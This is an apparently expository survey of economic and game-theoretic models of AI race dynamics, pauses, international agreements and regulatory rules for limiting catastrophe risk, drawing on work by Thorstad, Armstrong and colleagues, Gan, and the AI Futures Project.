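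Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's 2020 model one of the best arguments that it does. In that model, society divides its workers and scientists between producing consumer goods and producing safety, and moves more of them to safety as it gets richer. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the danger in the model, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their new model withstands his criticism. Its hazard rate depends directly on the level of technology, which seems to answer the objection.

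He also points out that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids could save the Earth, but someone could also use it to steer one toward us. The new model deals with this only by assuming that β is greater than α, which means that society can always lower the hazard rate by putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If that is false, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

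Thorstad's last objection is that societies may spend too little on safety. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would rather leave the cost to others, and politicians seldom look beyond the next election. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely concede this, saying that growth helps to the extent that governments weigh safety against consumption properly, now or eventually. The objection is especially serious for AI because a country in a race may neglect safety however rich it is.

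*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) also criticizes looking at cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period. The choice between these measures matters in the simulation because the ten-year jump lowers one and raises the other.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by managing all the other dangers. This possibility is the strongest reason to think that delaying AI in particular would prolong the danger.

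### From technology in general to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology evenly, but some readers have applied it directly to AI. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to danger, and concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". This treats AI as a state risk, where the danger depends on how long the steps take. If the danger comes from taking each step, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of an AI with unknown effects, finishing sooner doesn't help.

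An AI slowdown also leaves other technology advancing. Suppose that all the transition risk in the first speed example comes from AI, and that only a part s of the 0.2 in state risk depends on how soon AI arrives. If v is now the speed of AI alone, the total hazard is

(0.2 − s) + s/v + 0.05v.

Slowing AI a little is safer whenever s is less than 0.05, which is a quarter of the state risk. If s is 0.0125, the safest speed for AI is half the present one, whereas the safest speed for technology as a whole was twice the present one. Both results use the same figures for the danger and differ only in whether the change of speed applies to AI alone or to all technology.

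The size of s depends on how much AI would contribute to progress in other fields. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that halting AI would be like halting technology itself, since AI that can replace human workers would eventually drive most innovation. On this view, pausing AI now is like pausing electricity in 1880. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* counters that regulating nuclear power probably did slow American growth over the following decades, but other industries kept innovating. The electricity comparison is more convincing for a permanent ban than for a delay of a few years, during which the world would still grow at roughly its usual rate rather than stagnate.

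Progress in other fields could make delaying AI more or less dangerous. For example, biotechnology might make it easier to build a virus before AI makes it easier to stop one. When people slow down one technology, they may also turn to a worse substitute. *Safe stasis fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power, which led to more coal use because demand for energy kept growing.

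Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes viruses easier to engineer may well do more for safety than changing the pace of all research, and they don't claim that slowing a single technology is a mistake. In their model, a planner can ban a risky technology, and the ban counts as a safety measure rather than slower progress. They deny that their paper supports Andreessen's opposition to strict rules for AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Philip Trammell*, he is still studying how the order in which technologies arrive affects the danger.

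### Other catastrophes as the worst case of delay

A small reduction in AI risk is usually enough to justify a short delay, despite the danger from other sources. Suppose that launching AI today would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, that everything else poses a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent, and that a successful launch would end all those other dangers at once. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk to about 9.9 percent. If the other hazards total 1 percent a year, the delay has to lower the launch risk to about 9.1 percent. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends on safety productivity, the amount of catastrophe risk that a month of safety research removes. Removing 0.01 percentage points a month is more than enough in the first case, and removing 0.1 is more than enough in the second. If AI would end only half of the other dangers, the research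 needs to remove only half as much risk.

Long delays are harder to justify. Over the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest might be enough, a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent adds up to an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and one of 1 percent adds up to 55 percent. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone would still prefer even the 55 percent risk. But if AI would have prevented those catastrophes, 8 percent is already too high for someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent.

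The other dangers have to be man-made to matter on this scale. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that we either make AGI go well "or we wait for the asteroid to hit". Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, or less than 0.01 percent over eighty years.

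Plain maxmin still gives no answer, because extinction is possible whether AI comes early or late. Maxmin expected utility can favor launching or waiting, depending on how high the launch risk could be. Suppose an official cares only about humanity's survival, thinks the other dangers could carry up to a 1 percent chance of extinction a year, and expects a year of safety work to remove a tenth of the launch risk. If the launch risk could be as high as 20 percent, the lowest chance of survival is 80 percent with an immediate launch and about 81 percent with a year's delay, so the official should wait. If the launch risk is at most 5 percent, the figures are 95 and 94.5 percent, and the official should launch.

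The argument that stagnation makes catastrophe certain applies only if the halt never ends and the rest of technology either stops too or never makes the world safe. A permanent ban on AI might meet those conditions, but a pause with an end date does not.

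## Models of racing against a less cautious rival

A pause with an end date can still go badly if a less careful rival keeps working through it and builds the system that matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe this worry as an obstacle to slowing AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival.

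### A one-year pause

Suppose the leader's AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the leader pressed ahead, and a 10 percent chance if it first paused for a year of safety work. The rival's AI would have a 40 percent chance. Only the first AI matters, because whoever builds it can stop the other. If q is the chance that the rival overtakes the leader during the pause, the total risk from pausing is

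0.10 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.10 + 0.30q.

This is less than 20 percent only if q is below one third. In general, pausing lowers the risk if q is below

(leader's risk now − leader's risk after the pause) / (rival's risk − leader's risk after the pause).

If the year of safety work cut the leader's risk only to 18 percent, q would have to be below 9 percent. If the rival's AI were no more dangerous than the leader's is now, pausing could not raise the risk. The case for racing therefore depends on the rival being close behind and considerably more dangerous.

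Plain maxmin again gives no answer, but maxmin expected utility selects the option whose highest possible risk is lower. If q could be as high as 100 percent, the highest risk is 40 percent for pausing and 20 percent for racing, so the rule favors racing. If the officials can establish that q is at most 30 percent, the highest risk for pausing falls to 19 percent and the rule favors pausing.

This comparison is biased against pausing because it considers the worst case for a pause but assumes that a leader who races always wins. If the rival has a chance p of winning even when the leader races, the risk from racing is 0.20 + 0.20p. When p is 20 percent, racing carries a 24 percent risk, and pausing is better as long as q is below 47 percent. If p, like q, could be as high as 100 percent, the worst-case risk is 40 percent for both options.

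The rival may also respond to a sprint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), fear of falling behind contributed to unsafe choices. If a sprint led the rival to cut safety until its risk reached 60 percent, that would be the highest risk from racing, and maxmin expected utility would favor the pause.

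Finally, the rival might slow down if the leader does. If it would otherwise be certain to overtake, pausing is better only if the rival slows with a probability above two thirds. The mere possibility that it will slow doesn't help under a worst-case rule, because the officials still have to plan for a rival that doesn't. They need some assurance, which an agreement with inspections might provide. The table shows the highest risk for each option, with each row keeping the assumptions above it except where it replaces them:

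| Assumption | Racing | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| A leader who races always wins | 20% | 40% |
| A leader who races can lose | 40% | 40% |
| A sprint makes the rival more careless | 60% | 40% |
| The rival is certain to pause too, and the leader stays ahead | 60% | 10% |

All these figures assume that the first AI ends the danger from the second. If both developers finish their systems whatever happens, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 52 percent without the pause and 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46 percent with it. In that case, the pause lowers the risk even if the rival is certain to overtake.

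### Trading safety for speed

In the example above, the rival is careless by nature. In formal models of AI races, carelessness can instead result from competition. Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016).

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

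Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e. But the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(en),

or teams choose full safety if this is more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

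If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on D, its capability advantage over the second team. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level of s − D, where s is the leader's. Its payoff would be s − D if it won and s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. Winning is no better for the second team when s is at most D/e, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D is at least as large as e.

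A leader with an advantage of 0.4 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it insisted on full safety, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 40 percent. The leader would hate this result, but everyone else would be safer, because the second team would not have to take as many risks to win. The usual argument for racing therefore fails in this case, because it requires a rival that would be careless even without competition.

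*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, puts Jones's planner into a similar race. In Jones's model, the planner ran the AI for 40 years under log utility. If the loser consumes 30 percent less than the winner, a leader with an advantage worth 1.8 years of AI use has to run the AI for 139 years to discourage the other team, which raises the chance of extinction from 33 to 75 percent. With an advantage of about 3.6 years, the leader can stop at 40 years and still win.

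Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, a 33 percent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 percent risk if each knows both. Two teams that discover they are close in capability have a strong reason to cut safety.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer depends on how decisive a small advantage is. In their model, two players trade safety for performance, and the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. When luck matters enough, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because players who learn that they are far apart compete less. A leader who knows that the rival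 is years behind has little reason to refuse a pause, but without that knowledge may hurry unnecessarily. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction would ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay the bomb for more calculations. Emery and colleagues think the government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got.

In their model, the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as more of the total risk depends on the loser, because losers tend to be the weaker players, who cut safety more, and because each player is tempted to leave safety to the other. A careful leader therefore can't remove the danger by winning if the rival's system remains a threat.

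### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the industry toward speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

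For example, suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and each firm values a catastrophe at −20, its own success at 10 and a rival's success at 0. The expected value of building AGI first is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while the expected value of letting a rival build it first is 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 20 = −8. Each firm would therefore rather be first, though all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI.

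Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change this. At −2,000, the two values are −794 and −800, and being first is still better by 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the general point that a catastrophe shared by all competitors cancels out when each decides whether to move first. It cancels out only if the catastrophe is equally likely either way. If a firm could cut the probability from 40 to 30 percent by dropping out, dropping out would be worth −600, which is better than the −794 from being first. Fear of catastrophe can therefore give a firm a reason to hold back only if holding back would change the total risk.

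A race between two countries may also leave more room for restraint than a prisoner's dilemma does. In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a front-runner and a laggard each choose between racing and a moratorium. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Take two equally matched countries, and suppose that AI from a country that races is safe with a probability of 85 percent, while AI from a country that pauses is always safe. A catastrophe is worth 0. If racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 73 percent, the model's formulas imply:

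| Winner's advantage, W | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|
| Below 0.21 | Pause, whatever the other does |
| 0.21 to 0.47 | Do the same as the other |
| Above 0.47 | Race, whatever the other does |

Only the last row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row, a country that trusts its rival to pause has no reason to cheat, so the difficulty is establishing that trust. In the first row, neither country needs an agreement.

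### How rivals respond when one developer slows

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can help in some circumstances. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one lab could achieve by committing to a slower pace. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. The baseline, taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, is an illustration rather than a forecast. In it, racing labs spend half their computing power on research and take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent.

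A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a rule that binds all three labs and is chosen to maximize their joint payoff, the labs accept the month for a reduction of only 0.0025. Most of the difference arises because a lab that speeds up alone takes some of its rivals' chances of winning the prize, but if all three speed up together, nobody's chances improve. Each lab also counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds.

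One lab can therefore lower the risk by slowing down, but much less than a common rule would:

| Share of computing power spent on research | Risk if one lab slows to this level | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab slows to 0.06 percent, the others slow from 50 to 35 percent. But rivals don't always slow down in response. A lab that slows down improves the others' chances of winning, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make speed more valuable in the race among them. With three labs and a small slowdown, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it. If it is worth less, they speed up.

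The model treats the labs as equally careful, so we can learn little from it about a rival that is reckless by nature. But it shows why a promise to improve safety may not slow the race. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, the companies audit safety but don't limit speed. In Gan's model, raising safety research at every lab from 5 to 25 percent of computing power lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4 percent.

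Labs would also slow to the common rule's pace if they published every capability finding immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. But this remedy doesn't account for foreign rivals, who could use the findings too.

### When restraint is in a firm's own interest

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of a firm's full speed. Both firms risk losing their profits for good, but only when the more advanced firm is beyond the level that safety research can handle. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's AI improves.

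Racing instead of keeping the safe pace adds 1 − g of capability per unit of time. The resulting increase in profits gives the two cutoffs for the hazard, averaged in a particular way over a race:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent safe pace.
- From there up to (1 − g) × α, both racing and restraint can persist.
- Above (1 − g) × α, restraint can persist, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed can't.

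In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. Two equally advanced firms would each get a payoff of 0.400 by keeping the safe pace together and 0.345 by racing. But a leader that keeps the safe pace until a racing rival catches up, and then races too, gets only 0.340. Both firms therefore want an agreement to keep the safe pace, but a firm can't bring it about just by adopting that pace first.

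Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if the rival never does, because the safe period is worth more than the part of the lead that is lost. Greater danger makes a unilateral slowdown more attractive to the leader here, whereas in the one-year example a more dangerous rival made it less attractive. The results differ because the hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on how far AI has advanced, not on who built it.

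The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain. Firms often have internal models that outsiders can't see, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of hazard, restraint lasts only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside each firm could shorten this delay.

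### A lone pause and an agreed one

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) compares a pause by one country with a pause by two. The leading country starts six months ahead. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs about 12 months to catch up.

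If the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and to 27 percent if both do. An agreement therefore adds little when the pause is no longer than the rival needs to catch up. Its main advantage is that it allows a longer pause. If both pause for 24 months, the chance falls to 7 percent.

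Pausing works this well only if the leader moves its research effort into safety. If the leader instead gives all its computing power to customers for 12 months, the risk is 71 percent and the follower gets ahead. Slowing down at the wrong time can also increase the risk. A limit on the leader's monthly risk mainly slows the later, more dangerous part of development. This raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent because the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous.

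The results are much less encouraging if the follower completes its own AI whatever the leader does. The risk is then 99 percent with racing, 94 percent after the leader's 12-month pause and 79 percent after a joint 24-month pause. As in the one-year example, pausing still lowers the risk, but most of the danger comes from a system the leader doesn't control.

### What an agreement has to overcome

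Each country may be tempted to pause in public and race in secret. In Gan's illustrative game, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, both go back to racing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of timely discovery is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent.

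Neither country will pay more for inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. At Gan's baseline cost, they can afford enough monitoring only if they have at least 6.9 months to discover a secret program and respond.

The time the follower would need to catch up through a secret program shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power and a program that starts later advances faster. Catching up would take 12 months if the program began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though both countries have kept their promises and the difference in capability hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause.

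Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5 by making cooperation safer. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the baseline monitoring cost.

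Monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable on average still leaves a cheater with a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing this to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay. A government that judged the agreement by what would happen if the other side cheated might therefore reject it, even though signing would serve it better on average. If it also considered the worst outcome without an agreement, it would have to compare a successful cheat, worth 0.6, with a race that could end in catastrophe.

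The threat to resume racing has to be believable too. If a race had the 80 percent risk in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather let a cheater win than resume racing, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research during the pause lowers the risk of a later race, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost, the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

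*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a different kind of bargain, in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. For AI, it would matter a great deal what the leader shares. In Gan's model, halving the spread of capability discoveries lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, so sharing more of them would give the leader less time to respond to cheating. Sharing safety research would make the follower's AI less dangerous without helping the follower catch up.

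## Simulated rules that limit both danger and delay

Without an agreement, a leading country can pause only for about as long as its rival needs to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator in that position could guarantee both that the monthly danger from AI stays below a fixed ceiling and that no stage of AI development arrives more than a year late. The answer depends mostly on safety productivity, which nobody has measured.

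### Where the two limits come from

Both limits come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It describes four ways for the US government to slow down its own AI companies:

- Stop all improvement of the most capable models for a while, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies have to publish.
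- Let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Cap the existential risk from each company, for example at 1 percent a month, as estimated by independent assessors.

In August the group thought a risk cap would be the best of these rules if done well, but also the hardest to do well. Even with a cap of 1 percent a month, if three companies each stay at the cap for 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.54 and the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent.

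The one-year deadline is the group's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if US progress stopped. The group puts the present US lead at four to eight months, but expects China to take longer than that because it would have less to copy.

Gan also takes the estimate of danger from the AI Futures Project. As in Gan's model of three racing labs, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control. The AI Futures Project gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them.

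### Turning computing power into safety

In the model, a lab running at full speed gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. It reduces state risk and transition risk in the same proportion:

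hazard rate = (state risk + transition risk) × exp(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. More computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. If the lab moves all its computing power into safety research, the share spent on safety rises 20-fold, but safety knowledge grows only 2.7 times as fast.

Gan estimates safety productivity from another of the group's guesses, that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan attributes the whole reduction to a 12-month pause during which safety research keeps its usual 5 percent share. The cumulative hazard has to fall from 1.39 to 0.51, so each month of research must remove about 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan calls this rate the fitted productivity and expresses other possible values as fractions of it.

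### Learn, then replay

The ceiling in the scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. With no safety knowledge at all, the final model would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. S therefore has to reach at least ln 57, or 4.05. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, S grows by 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity. The lab then needs

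4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months in total, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus 12 more. If safety productivity is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 of the fitted value, no rule can keep both danger and delay within their limits.

A productivity of 0.57 may still be too low, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore looks for a rule that works in practice, and finds "learn-then-replay". The lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of its computing power at the start now takes an eighth. The lab then follows its original full-speed path exactly a year late and puts the other seven eighths into safety research.

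This rule meets the limits on both danger and delay if safety productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent under the rule, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the fitted value, the chance under the rule is 2 percent. Nobody knows whether any rule can meet both limits when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

Customers get no services for the first 30 months. Over five years, they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received, because computing power keeps growing and most of the value comes near the end. A regulator who can rule out productivity below the fitted value can reduce this loss. The lab then learns for 7.5 months and keeps serving some customers during the replay. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and an 8 percent risk remains.

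In the model, computing power grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. That is hard to believe of a lab with no paying customers for two and a half years. By the end of the replay, capability research alone needs four times all the computing power the lab owned at the start. Unless investors or the government paid for the expansion, the lab would miss the deadline.

The length of the deadline matters a great deal too. With the same ceiling, Gan's formulas give these minimum productivities, as fractions of the fitted value:

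| Delay allowed | No rule works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The choice of row is disputed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. If so, the United States might be able to delay for more than a year without losing its advantage.

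The rule has to work at every productivity the regulator can't rule out, so this is worst-case reasoning applied to two dangers at once. If the regulator can't rule out a productivity of, say, half the fitted value, the rule can't guarantee limits on both dangers, and the regulator has to give up one guarantee. The model is no use in deciding which, because it doesn't put a catastrophe and a lost lead on a common scale. To choose, the regulator would have to go back to comparisons like the one between a leader's AI and a careless rival's.

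### When slowing down adds danger

If safety research achieves nothing, a slower lab just spends more time with each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, a lab that may use only 7.7 percent of its computing power for capability research takes 30 months instead of 18. With useless safety research, that delay raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. A rule that lets the lab use only older models for research raises it to about 92 percent, because the rule slows the lab most near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

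An early pause is an exception, because a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk to about 70 percent even if nobody learns anything from it. The first model is fairly safe to have around, and after the pause the lab has four times the computing power, so it gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. But if hurrying makes each advance more dangerous, catching up faster could cancel the benefit.

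A burst of rapid progress after a pause ends is a bigger worry for long pauses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers an international deal that would halt progress in AI software from about 2030 while computing power kept growing. By 2033 there would be about 100 times as much computing power. If the deal then collapsed, progress that would have taken a year could take a couple of weeks.

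How productive safety research must be for a pause to help depends on when the pause starts. Suppose a lab pauses briefly and afterwards continues exactly as it would have done. The pause then lowers the total risk only if a month of research removes more than this share of all later hazard:

| Start of the pause | Share a month of research must remove |
|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.17% |
| Month 12 | 1.4% |
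| Month 17 | 24% |

At the start, research is enough even if it is only a fiftieth as productive as the fitted value. A month before the end, even all of the lab's computing power is not enough at the fitted productivity, because the current model is already very dangerous and there isn't much hazard left to prevent.

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, cares most about slowing down late, partly because smarter AI systems could then do much of the safety research. Gan tests this idea. If safety productivity stays constant and old knowledge stays useful, a 12-month pause works best at the very start, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Tripling the productivity of safety research by the end of the period doesn't change the best date. If half of all safety knowledge also goes out of date as AI advances, the best date moves to month 9. But waiting until then only lowers the risk from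 30 to 27 percent, and it requires a regulator who can still stop the lab.

Gan also tried the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to suit each assumption. The table shows how much each rule changed the chance of catastrophe:

| Rule | Least favorable case | Most favorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Early pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |
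| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Older models only for AI research | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |
| Risk ceiling | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |

Someone applying maxmin to these ten cases would choose the early pause. The risk ceiling has both the best and the worst possible results. A lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling does all its waiting late, when its models are most dangerous. At half the fitted productivity, it finishes 25 months late, and the total risk is higher than at full speed. A monthly limit on danger therefore does not reliably prevent catastrophe. Even with the deadline, a lab that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing one.

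### How much depends on one group's guesses

Gan says the inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates. The most fragile input is probably the guess that regulation would cut the risk to 40 percent. If the group had said 60 percent, the same method would have put safety productivity at 3.6 percent a month instead of 8.3, and no rule could have met both guarantees at the same ceiling.

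Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent instead of 75 percent and got the same minimum productivities, but only because the ceiling fell in proportion. With the ceiling unchanged and a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the lowest workable productivity drops from 0.57 to 0.35. Someone who is less worried about AI can therefore promise the same level of safety with much less productive research.

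The low remaining risks under learn-then-replay are Gan's own extrapolation. The AI Futures Project never said that a year's delay could bring the risk down to 8 or 2 percent. One of its forecasters, Lifland (2026), has since written in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, even with AI helping the safety researchers. If that is right, safety productivity is well below the fitted value, or it falls as researchers run out of easy problems. Either way, the two promises probably can't both be kept without China.

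The group's forecasts have also moved quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that their most aggressive forecaster previously gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, every forecaster thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

The group's preferred policy has also changed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and limit capability research to a fixed share. In their illustration, a typical company starts with 64 percent of its computing power going to capability research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point where AI rapidly improves itself. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent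 an AI takeover. The year is meant for negotiating something more lasting, such as the slowdown until 2040 that the group wants the United States and China to agree on.

The disclosures come first because a company can evade almost any rule by doing forbidden work on chips that the auditors can't see. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that regulators should slow research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Otherwise companies would build up unused improvements, and progress would jump as soon as the next run got approval.

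A fixed cap on research causes the same delay however productive safety research turns out to be, but the danger depends on that productivity. A ceiling on risk keeps the danger within its limit, but the delay varies and reaches 52 months in Gan's scenario if safety research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value. Because its delay is fixed, the research cap protects better against a rival. It also doesn't need assessors who can measure existential risk month by month. Lifland now prefers such caps to rules that block a model when its safety measures lag behind its capabilities.

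Lifland also likes waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new model for AI research. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

### A speed limit with no rival

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a much simpler answer, using a different model with a regulator and one firm whose technology may be good or bad for society. The firm decides how far to develop or deploy the technology and can't undo what it has done. Both learn about the dangers from greater use of the technology and from waiting. The firm may learn more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does.

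The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what the firm wants. It could respond with taxes, bans or complicated mixtures of the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst case than an adaptive speed limit. To set the limit, the regulator works out how far it would take the technology at each date if it controlled the firm but had only its own information. That level is the most the firm is allowed, and the regulator updates it as news comes in.

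Suppose, in a one-step example, that the technology is worth 10 to society if it is good and −30 if it is bad, but the firm suffers only half the harm, −15. Society should go ahead if the chance that the technology is good is above 75 percent. The firm wants to go ahead if that chance is above 60 percent.

If the regulator thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the technology is good, it should say no, because in the worst case the firm knows no more than the regulator and goes ahead anyway, and society can expect to lose 2. If the regulator thinks the chance is 80 percent, it should say yes, and society can expect to gain at least 2. Any private information the firm has can only raise this gain, because the firm holds back only when it puts the chance below 60 percent, and society would want it to hold back then too. A firm that knew the truth would go ahead only with a good technology,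 which would raise the expected gain to 8.

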